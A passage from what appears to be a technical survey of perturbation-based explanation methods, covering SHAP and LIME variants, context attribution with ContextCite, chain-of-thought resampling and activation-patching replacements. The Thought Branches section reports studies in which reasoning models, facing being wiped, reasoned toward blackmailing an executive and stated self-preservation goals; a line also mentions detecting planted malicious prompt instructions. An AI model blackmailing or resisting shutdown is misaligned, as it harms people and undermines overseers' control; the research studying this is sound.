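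How an image is revealed can matter as much as what fills the hidden parts. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) takes pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as the background, and gradually reveals both from an uninformative starting state. It records the difference between the model's two outputs at each stage. If the fully revealed images produce clearly different outputs, earlier differences in the same direction count as evidence and those in the opposite direction count as contradiction. If the final outputs hardly differ, all the earlier differences count as fragility. In an audit of 72 image classifiers, changing only the way the images were revealed raised the total response by nearly 80%. Evidence barely changed while fragility more than quadrupled, so most of the increase came from pairs whose complete images the models treated almost alike. Unrealistic partial images are one possible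 cause, but Lei You notes that fragility alone isn't enough to identify the cause, since it can also arise in other ways, such as when a model is close to undecided.

### Generated fill-ins

A generative model can fill a removed region with plausible content, which keeps the altered input closer to the data manifold. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, do this for time series such as heart recordings. Their system, TimeX++, learns a mask that marks the important stretches of a recording. A second network then builds a complete recording around them, so the classifier's input has no gaps, and a penalty discourages results that drift away from the distribution of real recordings.

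A fill-in of this kind approximates a draw from the conditional distribution, so it can understate the importance of correlated features. Suppose we remove a dog's snout from a picture to measure how much a classifier relies on it. A good generator uses the surrounding ears, eyes and fur to fill the gap with another snout. The prediction hardly changes, so the snout scores close to zero even if the classifier depends on it heavily. The score shows that the rest of the picture made a snout predictable, but it doesn't show that the classifier ignores snouts. A grey patch would look unnatural, but it might have revealed more about whether the classifier relies on the snout.

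Sridhar and colleagues note that generative methods are often complex and can introduce artefacts. If the generator produces a blurry snout or a cat's nose, the change in the classifier's output partly reflects that mistake, and the score combines the behaviour of both models. TimeX++ trains its generator partly to keep the classifier's original label, so the generator could learn to supply evidence for that label itself. Zheng and colleagues include terms intended to keep the generated recordings realistic and tied to the mask, but because training also rewards preserving the label, a preserved label is weak evidence that the marked stretches were sufficient. A simple check is to compare scores from several fill-ins, including one from a generator that has never had access to the classifier.

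### Narrowing the reference distribution

The replacements in SHAP usually come from the whole population, even when the question is about cases similar to the one being explained. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, illustrate the problem with two features and the model

f(x) = 2x₂² if x₁ > 0, and −x₂² otherwise

With x₂ fixed at 2, the output is 8 when x₁ is positive and −4 when it is negative. A small change in x₁ can switch the output between these values only when x₁ is near zero. SHAP and LIME nevertheless give x₁ a constant score on each side of zero, so the score does not shrink as x₁ moves away from zero.

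Their alternative, Neighbourhood SHAP, keeps the Shapley formula and gives more weight to replacement values close to the case. If r is the usual reference distribution, marginal or conditional, the new one is proportional to

exp(−D²/σ²) × r

where D is the distance between the replacement values and the case's own values for the removed features. The next table works the example through for independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, marginal draws and σ = 0.71, which makes the kernel a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5.

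| x₁ | Output | SHAP: x₁ | SHAP: x₂ | Neighbourhood SHAP: x₁ | Neighbourhood SHAP: x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4 | −3.75 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −1.17 |
| −0.1 | −4 | −3.75 | −0.75 | −4.35 | −0.44 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 4.35 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 8 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 0.37 | 2.41 |

With the narrower distribution, x₁ dominates close to the boundary and loses most of its score one unit away. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues found that a straight line fitted near the case gives x₂ a positive score when x₁ is just below zero, because the line is also fitted to the steep rise on the other side. The score should be negative there, and Neighbourhood SHAP keeps it negative.

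The method also changed the sign of a score on real data. A model predicted daily bicycle hires for a day with a temperature of 0.82 on a normalised scale, where the median day was 0.50. The temperature had a positive score when the day was compared with all days, but a negative score when it was compared with similar days. The recorded hires show the same pattern, as temperature and hires correlate at +0.47 overall and −0.08 among days within 0.05 of that temperature. The local correlation is weak and describes the data rather than the model, but it fits the idea that warmth encourages cycling until it gets too hot.

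Narrowing the distribution also makes spliced inputs more realistic. If the data form a ring, combining one point's horizontal position with another's vertical position often gives a point in the hole or outside the ring, but combining two close neighbours usually gives a point near the ring. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues trained classifiers to tell spliced rows from real ones, and the classifiers did significantly worse when the neighbourhood was small. Unlike conditional draws, marginal draws from a small neighbourhood still give unused features a score of zero. Neighbourhood SHAP is therefore an appealing compromise in the dispute over correlated features, at least when the data have few enough dimensions for distances to be meaningful.

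As with LIME, the user has to choose the width, σ, and a small σ makes the scores noisier. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest plotting the scores over a range of widths, which takes no extra model queries because the method reweights the same outputs. As σ grows, the scores approach those of ordinary SHAP. As σ shrinks, they all approach zero, because the replacements approach the original values. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the neighbourhood's average prediction, so they need to be rescaled before they are compared across widths.

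A feature can also have a small Neighbourhood SHAP score when the model is sensitive to it. If replacement homes range evenly from 85 to 95 square metres, their average predicted price is €450,000, the same as that of the 90-square-metre home, so floor area scores zero even though the predicted price rises by €5,000 per square metre. Neighbourhood SHAP measures how far a case stands out from others like it, so an owner who wants to know the value of one more square metre still needs the slope of price against floor area.

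## Changing the text a language model reads or writes

Words are discrete, so a researcher cannot change text by an arbitrarily small amount, as they can a pixel's brightness or a home's floor area. Deleting "not" from "The film was not bad" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, while masking it leaves a visible gap. Paraphrasing the sentence as "The film was decent" changes more words but keeps most of the meaning. A language model that regenerates everything after "The film was" could write almost anything. The number of changed words is therefore a poor measure of distance between texts, and the researcher has to choose both the kind of change and its unit, which may be a word, a sentence or a passage.

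### Deleting words

LIME's text version deletes words. For a document with d distinct words, it picks a number s from 1 to d, each equally likely, then chooses s words at random and removes every occurrence of them. It makes 5,000 such copies by default and fits a linear surrogate to ones and zeros that mark which words remain. The weight of a copy depends only on t = s/d, the share of distinct words it has lost:

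exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))²/(2ν²))

At the default width, ν = 0.25, a copy that has lost half its words has a weight of 0.50, and one that has lost 90% has a weight of 0.02. For a long document, the weighted average loss is about 30% of the distinct words. The effective sample size is about 3,300, so the kernel has more influence here than in the tabular version, but the neighbourhood is still wide.

In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) worked out what the coefficients converge to. For a long document and a very large width, the result simplifies to

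βⱼ ≈ 3 × (average of f over copies that keep word j − the same average for a typical word)

The factor of 3 corrects for how LIME samples. A copy that keeps one word has probably lost few words, so it keeps any other word two-thirds of the time. If a model outputs 1 whenever "food" appears and 0 otherwise, the bracket is 1 − 2/3, and multiplying by 3 gives "food" the correct coefficient of 1.

The formula also shows that a wide neighbourhood can produce the same coefficients for models that behave differently. Two words each get a coefficient of about 0.5 whether the model outputs 1 only when both appear or when either appears. Deleting one of the words from the complete document would distinguish the two cases, because the output would drop by 1 in the first and stay the same in the second.

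As with tables, the width can change a coefficient's sign. In one document, Mardaoui and Garreau found that the word "came" had a negative coefficient at ν ≈ 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The weighted copies of a long document are missing about 14% of their words at ν ≈ 0.1 and 25% at 0.2.

Their theory covers models that read a document as a TF-IDF vector, a list of scores that are high for words frequent in the document but rare elsewhere. The vector always has length 1, so deleting some words raises the scores of the rest. For a linear model of this kind, LIME's coefficient for a word is therefore about 1.36 times the word's actual contribution. This factor is roughly the same for all words, so their ranking does not change.

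Language models have since moved from TF-IDF to attention, which combines information from all the words using weights that depend on the text. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) extended the theory to a classifier with one attention layer, where LIME replaces each deleted word with a token that stands for an unknown word. A word's LIME coefficient is roughly proportional to its contribution minus the replacement token's contribution at the same position. A word that affects the prediction can therefore score zero if the replacement token contributes the same amount. The formula closely matched LIME's output on real reviews, but the proof does not extend to deeper networks.

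### Texts the model never saw in training

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, ask what a score means when deletion produces unfamiliar text. They imagine training BERT, an early language model, to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. If LIME replaces a word with a mask token, every explanation depends on the model's prediction for that token. The dictionary never includes the token, so the prediction largely reflects the model's starting weights and training settings, whereas people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. Hase and colleagues accept that the replacement changed the output, but they object to treating that change as evidence of what the model learned.

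One study compared five ways of removing text from BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, training ten copies of each on two datasets. It measured accuracy after removing 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. Accuracy was highest when the removed tokens were replaced with mask tokens or the model's attention to them was blocked. Replacing tokens with zeros gave accuracy up to 10 points lower than masking, and averaging over plausible words from a generative model was often more than 10 points below the best method.

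The poor result for plausible words is only weak evidence that they were unfamiliar. A generator that fills the gap in "The film was …" may insert "good" or "terrible", so that the original label no longer fits. Accuracy would then fall even if the new sentence looked ordinary.

Hase and colleagues addressed this by adding cut copies of the texts to the training data, with 50% to 95% of the tokens missing and the labels unchanged. This improved accuracy on cut texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered it by an average of 0.7 points on complete ones. It also changed the apparent quality of explanations. On a dataset of yes-or-no reading questions, removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the ordinary models' confidence by 52 points and the retrained models' by 36. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find deletions with large effects. The drop may also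 be smaller because the retrained models learned to spread their reliance over more words.

When these experiments were done, researchers could easily retrain the classifier they wanted to explain. Much of the later work explains large generative models and removes whole sentences or passages. The problem is milder there because a prompt missing one sentence usually still reads like ordinary text, but removing half the sentences can leave a strange document.

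### Attributing an answer to passages in the prompt

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts LIME's approach to find which parts of the documents in a prompt led a language model to its answer. It splits the documents into sentences and makes copies of the prompt, keeping or removing each sentence with equal probability. For each copy, it computes the probability p of the original answer, without generating a new one. It then fits a linear formula to log(p/(1 − p)), which, unlike p, has no upper or lower limit.

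The fit uses lasso regression, which penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and so sets many coefficients to exactly zero. This works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 copies were enough to fit the coefficients for 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 copies, it matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time. One of their two measures is how well the scores predict the effect of removing random sets of sentences, which gives ContextCite an advantage because it fits its scores to changes of that kind. In separate tests, it ranked a planted malicious instruction first more than 95% of the time.

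ContextCite has no distance kernel, so the removal rate sets the width of its neighbourhood. With 98 sentences and a removal rate of one half, almost every copy loses between 35 and 63 sentences, and none comes close to the original prompt. *AttriBoT* (2024) writes the sampling rule with an adjustable probability p, which shows that one half is a choice.

To calculate how much this choice matters, suppose an answer scores 1 if the prompt supports it and 0 otherwise. The table gives the linear coefficient for each of two passages, with unlimited copies and no penalty.

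| Share of passages removed | Either passage is enough | Both passages are needed |
|---|---|---|
| one passage at a time | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 |

At a removal rate of 50%, duplicates and passages that depend on each other get the same score. Scores at lower rates measure the effect of small changes to the complete prompt, and scores at higher rates measure what a passage can do almost alone. When passages interact, ContextCite's surrogate and one-at-a-time removal measure different quantities, although *AttriBoT* describes the first as an approximation to the second.

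Duplicates are common in practice. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied questions about long illustrated documents, where a sentence may restate a number from a chart. For about one in five questions in one benchmark, a required fact was restated exactly outside the location marked as its source. They masked the marked location, then every known location of the fact, and counted how many originally correct answers stayed correct.

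| Model | Answers tested | Survived masking the marked location | Survived masking every known location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% |

For 41% to 56% of the answers, masking only the marked location didn't affect correctness, but masking every location where the researchers had found the fact did. The samples are small, and the researchers chose prompts that repeated the fact, so these figures don't give the rate for ordinary prompts. Some answers stayed correct after the full masking because the fact was still visible in a figure or logo that the researchers had missed.

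ContextCite also split the credit among passages that stated the same fact. With the text-only model and 128 copies of each prompt, the best rank of the marked passage averaged 13.0 when the fact appeared elsewhere and 2.7 when it did not. The marked passage's score was about a third as large when the fact appeared elsewhere, although the scores of all the passages stating the fact added up to roughly the usual amount. A reader who looked only at the top few passages could miss the fact.

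Yuan and colleagues point out that removing a fact from one location tests whether the answer depends on that location. Testing whether it depends on the fact itself requires removing every copy. Neither test shows which copy the model used. They built a system that finds copies automatically and masks them together. On three models, it closed 78% of the gap between masking the marked location and masking all known ones.

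Other successors have focused on reducing computation. *TracLLM* (2025) argues that Shapley methods need too much computation or perform poorly on long prompts, and presents a system designed for such prompts. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few model calls are enough to approximate the effects of all single deletions, provided the model is suitably stable. Estimating these effects with fewer calls does not solve the problem of duplicates, because the exact effect of deleting either copy alone may be zero.

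### Forcing an answer or regenerating the reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Deleting a step from that chain raises a harder version of the duplicate problem, because the model may write the same idea again later.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of measuring a sentence's importance. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences each.

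The older method interrupts the model and forces it to answer immediately. The researchers did this 100 times at each point and measured how much each new sentence changed the distribution of answers. Sentences in which the model did calculations had the largest effects.

The newer method, resampling, cuts the text just before a sentence and lets the model write a new continuation through to the final answer. They generated 100 continuations from each point, and defined the importance of sentence S as

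D(answers when a different sentence replaces S ‖ answers when S stays)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They excluded continuations whose first sentence was too similar in meaning to S, so a paraphrase did not count as removing the step. By this measure, the most important sentences were those that made plans or expressed uncertainty, including those that reconsidered earlier work.

One problem asked how many binary digits are needed for the base-16 number 66666. The model first headed towards 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13, the model started converting the number to decimal, and continuations that included this sentence were much more likely to reach 19. Forcing the model to answer immediately did not reveal the sentence's role, because the model had not yet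 done the calculation.

Both rankings are valid, because forced answers show when the text so far is enough for the model to answer, while resampling shows where the reasoning changed course. A calculation can be essential yet score low under resampling if the model almost always carries it out after choosing the plan.

Bogdan and colleagues also blocked later text from attending to one sentence at a time. The effects on later sentences had an average rank correlation of only 0.20 with those from resampling, or 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. They consider this meaningful agreement because both measures are noisy and capture partly different things, but acknowledge that blocking attention puts the model in an unfamiliar situation.

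### Editing a step by hand

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether handwritten edits give the same results as sentences the model might have written itself. In their main scenario, an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. They collected 20 chains of thought from each of four reasoning models, all of which led to blackmail, and generated 100 continuations per sentence.

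They then inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to reconsider. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model or from the same model in a different context. All of them had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. When the researchers instead sampled sentences from the model at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, with reductions of up to 100%. Doubts can therefore reverse the decision, although someone who tested only the handwritten sentences would conclude that they hardly matter.

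The results were less clear for the text just after the insertion. The next table shows how often that text continued without regard to the insertion or changed the plan, including in a second scenario about whistleblowing and in mathematics problems.

| Task | Handwritten: ignored | Sampled: ignored | Handwritten: changed plan | Sampled: changed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 24.5% | 11.4% | 64.7% | 67.4% |
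| Whistleblowing | 14.0% | 7.1% | 78.5% | 87.4% |
| Mathematics | 9.2% | 32.3% | 64.7% | 55.1% |

In mathematics, the model ignored handwritten sentences less often than sampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. In the blackmail scenario, the model was about equally likely to change its plan immediately after either kind of sentence, so its tendency to ignore unfamiliar text cannot explain the whole difference in outcomes.

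Sampled sentences may have more effect partly because of their content. "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go almost anywhere, while the sampled sentence "However, that's speculative" was a reply to the particular idea before it. The researchers also gave an AI agent access to the model's word probabilities so that it could write more likely insertions, but these still had less effect than sampled sentences.

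Sampled sentences are better for testing whether the model would have acted differently if it had come to doubt its plan. An engineer who intends to insert a fixed warning into the reasoning needs to test that exact warning, however unnatural it is.

### When a deleted idea comes back

An idea can reappear elsewhere in the text even after the sentence that stated it is resampled. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea stopped reappearing, and defined its resilience as the number of rounds this took. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the least resilient, disappearing after about one to four rounds.

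They then recalculated importance using only continuations in which the idea never returned. Ordinary resampling had made all kinds of sentence look about equally important. Under the stricter rule, plans stood out, while self-preservation statements had a divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome that starts at 50%, that is a shift of about 2 to 4 percentage points.

The high score for plans may overstate their importance. A continuation that never mentions anything like threatening the executive is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever effect the original sentence had, so keeping only those continuations selects for the outcome as well as removing the idea. This kind of selection would tend to raise the score for self-preservation too, which makes its tiny value more convincing. However, that score covers only written statements, and Macar and colleagues acknowledge that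 a model's internal goals may not appear in its text.

The choice of text unit also matters. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) argues that sentence boundaries do not reliably match steps in reasoning. In its method, the model writes one complete thought at a time and marks where each ends. When the model locates an error, it keeps the thoughts before the error and regenerates the rest. These units are cleaner, but the results describe the model working in that format, which may differ from its usual reasoning.

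Some influences on a model's reasoning can't be removed by deleting a single step. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion. They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the model give the suggested answer more often, by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose a chain of thought that gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its first sentence, then its first two, and so on, into a prompt without the hint, and had the model finish 100 times from each point.

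As Macar and colleagues copied more sentences, the share of continuations that reached the hinted answer usually rose gradually. Removing any one sentence would probably have shown little effect, even though the sentences together carried much of the hint's influence. The researchers compare copying sentences to activation patching, with written reasoning in place of activations.

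## Choosing the replacement in activation patching

Activation patching overwrites part of a model's internal state, and the researcher must choose what to overwrite it with. The options resemble those for a removed input feature, and include zero, an average, random noise and a value from another case. A bad choice is harder to spot than it is with input features, because nobody can look at a vector of several thousand numbers and see that it is unrealistic, as they could with a nine-room studio.

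### Restoring a behaviour or breaking it

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the three runs that patching usually takes. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in". In the patched run, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with its value from the clean run.

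To measure how far "Paris" comes back, researchers often use the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". The patching effect is then

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75.

A researcher can also do the reverse, putting a corrupted activation into a clean run to see whether it disrupts the behaviour, as in the earlier experiment that put Louvre activations into the Colosseum prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not symmetric. Restoring a clean activation shows whether it is enough to bring the behaviour back, while replacing it with a corrupted one shows whether the behaviour depends on it when the rest of the run is intact.

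They illustrate the difference with three components, A, B and C, of which only C affects the output directly.

| How C works | Found by restoring one component at a time | Found by breaking one component at a time |
|---|---|---|
| needs both A and B | C | A, B and C |
| needs either A or B | A, B and C | C |

If C needs both A and B, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted. Breaking A alone also has no effect if either input is enough, since B still works. Language models contain this kind of redundancy. Some attention heads, the parts of a model that copy information between word positions, become active only when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where such backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so breaking the original component revealed only about 30% of its contribution.

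Restoring can also hide the earlier steps of a computation. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" after a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron recognises the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because the neuron's clean activation already reflects the information the head copied.

### What each replacement removes

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the main replacements. In the table, a(x) is the component's activation on prompt x.

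| Replacement | New activation |
|---|---|
| zero | 0 |
| mean | the average of a over a set of prompts |
| resampling | a(x′), where x′ is a random prompt from the set |
| counterfactual | a(x*), where x* is x with the relevant fact changed |
| Gaussian noise | a(x) plus random noise |
| optimised constant | the fixed value that does the least damage |

A replacement can damage the output in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that later layers need. Spoofing adds misleading information, so that later layers treat the prompt as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Researchers measuring how much a component matters usually care only about deletion.

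Suppose a component's activation is −1 on half the prompts and +1 on the rest, and later layers use only its absolute value. Resampling, which replaces the activation with its value on another prompt, never changes the output. Mean replacement inserts zero, a value the component never takes, and changes the output on every prompt, so the component appears important. That conclusion is correct if "important" means that later layers need a value of size 1, but wrong if it means that they use the component to tell prompts apart.

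Counterfactual replacement is the most targeted, as the Louvre example showed, but it misses components that treat both prompts alike. Swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in "Angela Merkel is the leader of" can't reveal a component that only detects that the answer should be a country. The method also needs closely matched prompts, usually with the same words in almost every position. Li and Janson point out that such pairs may be impossible to construct for more general behaviours, and that a(x*) can still contain useful information about the original prompt.

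### Noise and token replacement in GPT-2

Zhang and Nanda made the first systematic comparison of these choices, using OpenAI's GPT-2 models. Kevin Meng and colleagues had earlier used Gaussian noise to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLP layers, which process each word position separately. They corrupted a prompt by adding noise to the embeddings of the words naming the subject, which are the vectors that represent those words at the model's input. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings.

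Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with noise and with token replacement, which swaps the subject for a similar one. They used 145 pairs of factual prompts that matched in length but had different answers, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about Kyoto's Kinkakuji Temple. In each patched run, they restored several neighbouring MLP layers at the last word of the subject. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but token replacement produced only a weak one. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together.

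Zhang and Nanda also used a task with two names, in which the prompt "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" should be completed with "Mary". Earlier work had mapped the heads that GPT-2 small uses for this task. They corrupted the second "John", restored one head at a time and flagged every head whose effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects by probability, token replacement flagged five helpful heads and noise flagged four, with only three in common.

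Noise also gave a negative score to head 0.10, which is in the model's first layer and helps by detecting that a name has appeared twice. This head receives the noisy embeddings directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared under noise.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms by giving it inputs unlike any in training. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the final answer gave the correct name an average attention of 0.58. Under noise, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. This is weak evidence of a breakdown, because working heads would also split their attention if the noise hid which name was repeated. In a more convincing test, Zhang and Nanda restored the clean activations of the heads that normally steer the copying heads away from the repeated name. This recovered all of the logit difference after token replacement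 (an effect of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

Token replacement sometimes gives a sharper peak than noise. When GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, did addition and subtraction, the peak from token replacement was up to four times as sharp. The two methods nearly matched on multiplication. Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement where suitable pairs exist, because it keeps the corrupted prompt within the normal range of inputs. They do not claim that results from noise are generally illusory or inflated.

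Even with token replacement, the result depends on which word changes. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the repeated name, they missed at least two of the three main copying heads. When they instead replaced the first two names with unrelated ones and left the repeated name alone, they found all three with most measures. The first corruption mainly changes which name is the answer, while the second changes the names that the copying heads read.

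The strength of the corruption also limits what a measure can detect. After token replacement, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. One known harmful head scored −0.022, which missed the cutoff of −0.027. The logit difference has no lower bound, and it detected the head.

### A constant that does the least damage

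Li and Janson propose replacing a component with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the originals, averaged over a set of prompts. They find it by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. No other replacement that is independent of the prompt can change the predictions less on average, because any such replacement is either a constant or a random draw from a set of constants, and a random draw changes them at least as much on average as the best constant does.

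They tested the method on GPT-2 small with the two-name task. The table shows the damage from replacing the median component with the optimised constant, as a share of the damage from replacing it under each method. It also shows how closely each method's ranking of components matches the counterfactual ranking.

| Replacement | Optimised constant's damage as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
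|---|---|---|
| zero | 11% | 0.59 |
| mean | 33% | 0.83 |
| resampling | 18% | 0.83 |
| optimised constant | 100% | 0.91 |
| counterfactual | 89% | 1 |

For the median component, setting the activation to zero did about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the optimised constant. Li and Janson attribute the excess entirely to spoofing, since neither value contains any information about the individual prompt.

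But the constant can contain information about the task. If most prompts need a name as the answer, gradient descent could find a constant that pushes the model towards names. The resulting damage measures how well the model could do without the component's prompt-specific information, which is the question Li and Janson ask. It does not measure everything the component contributes in an ordinary run. The method also does not constrain the constant to stay close to natural activations.

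The choice of replacement matters more when a researcher replaces many components together. In one test, Li and Janson looked for the best set of 1,000 connections between components and replaced the signals in all the others. With optimised constants, the remaining circuit's loss was 32% lower than with counterfactual replacement and 88% lower than with resampling. They conclude that small circuits explain the behaviour better than researchers had thought. However, part of the improvement could come from the constants, because training adjusts them to suit the remaining circuit.

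Li and Janson also repeated the factual-recall experiment on GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with an optimised constant instead of adding noise. They restored groups of five attention layers at the last word of the prompt. The highest recovery was 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant and 20.2% with noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

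They describe this as more precise localisation. But they trained each constant to recover as much of the correct answer's probability as possible, so a higher peak is partly what they optimised for. The low scores in the middle layers are better evidence, since the same training would have raised them if it could. Sharpness alone can't show which replacement is right. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments on MLP layers, noise produced the sharper peak.

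### Activations the model would not produce

An activation taken from a real prompt can become unnatural when a researcher inserts only part of it, as in the earlier disc example. Grant and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the natural activations form a convex shape other than a box aligned with the axes. By repeatedly swapping in one coordinate at a time, a researcher can build any combination of values that occur separately in natural activations. If no swap leaves the natural set, the set must contain every such combination, which makes it a box.

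Grant and colleagues then measured divergence for three methods:

- **Mean-difference patching** adds the difference between two groups' average activations. They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
- **Sparse autoencoders** re-express an activation as a small number of active features. The researchers replaced activations in the same model with the autoencoder's reconstructions.
- **Distributed alignment search (DAS)** learns directions in activation space that behave like the variables of a simpler, hypothesised algorithm. A researcher tests a direction by copying an activation's position along it from one run to another. Grant and colleagues tested a version called Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model.

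Grant and colleagues measured how far, on average, the altered activations would have to move for their distribution to match the natural one. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. They caution that this result does not invalidate the methods or the claims based on them.

Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim. If the next layer's weight matrix W maps a change v to zero (Wv = 0), the change is harmless to a claim about that layer's output, but it could still undermine a claim about how individual entries of the activation contribute to the output.

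Divergence is harmful when it makes the model produce the expected answer by an unusual route. Grant and colleagues show this with a small network that has four inputs and three hidden units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network's score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. They average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) in class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) in class B, so the mean difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The researchers add this vector to each class B activation.

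| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the decision to class A, but in case 1 the decision changes only through unit 3, which no natural activation switches on. The changed decision is therefore not enough to confirm that the vector captures the difference between the classes.

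In case 2, unit 1 is active only because half of the original fourth coordinate remains after patching. No natural class A activation has that 0.5, and without it unit 1 would be zero. Grant and colleagues suggest checking whether a patch switches on unusual units, but that check would miss case 2 because unit 1 is also active for a natural member of class A.

They also suggest moving patched activations to the nearest weighted average of natural class A activations. Both patched activations then become (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the score falls to zero. Grant and colleagues conclude that the divergence caused the change of class. The test does not fully confirm this, because the new point is the average of class A, and the network does not assign even that average to class A. The average of two natural activations can be unnatural, as in the example with −1 and +1.

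A patch can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and an extra context signal. After the case 1 patch, the network switches to class C once the signal exceeds 0.75, whereas with natural activations the signal would have to exceed 1.25. Testing the patch only at signal values below 0.75 would miss this difference.

### Training patches to stay close to natural activations

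Grant and colleagues try to reduce divergence by adding a penalty to the training of DAS. Suppose a patch should produce an activation that represents "Paris" and "English". They average natural activations with both properties to get a target, h_CL, and penalise the patched activation ĥ for differing from it:

loss = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

The first term penalises distance and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. A weight, ε, sets how much this penalty counts relative to the usual DAS loss, which rewards the expected change in output.

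In the 7-billion-parameter model, small values of ε reduced divergence without lowering the accuracy of the patches. Grant and colleagues also tested a version that applies the penalty only along the directions DAS has identified as causal. On artificial data with ten classes, training with this penalty alone gave a divergence of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for the usual loss, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The learned directions also worked better on classes left out of training.

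Across 30 training runs, lower divergence was correlated with higher accuracy on the new classes (R² = 0.73). The runs used different losses, so lower divergence may not have caused the higher accuracy.

The penalty reduces all divergence, harmless or harmful, and a small remaining divergence could still activate an unusual route. Grant and colleagues acknowledge both points and say they have no general way to tell which divergences are harmful. The target is also an average of natural activations, so it has the same weakness as the average of class A in their example.

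### Patching a single direction

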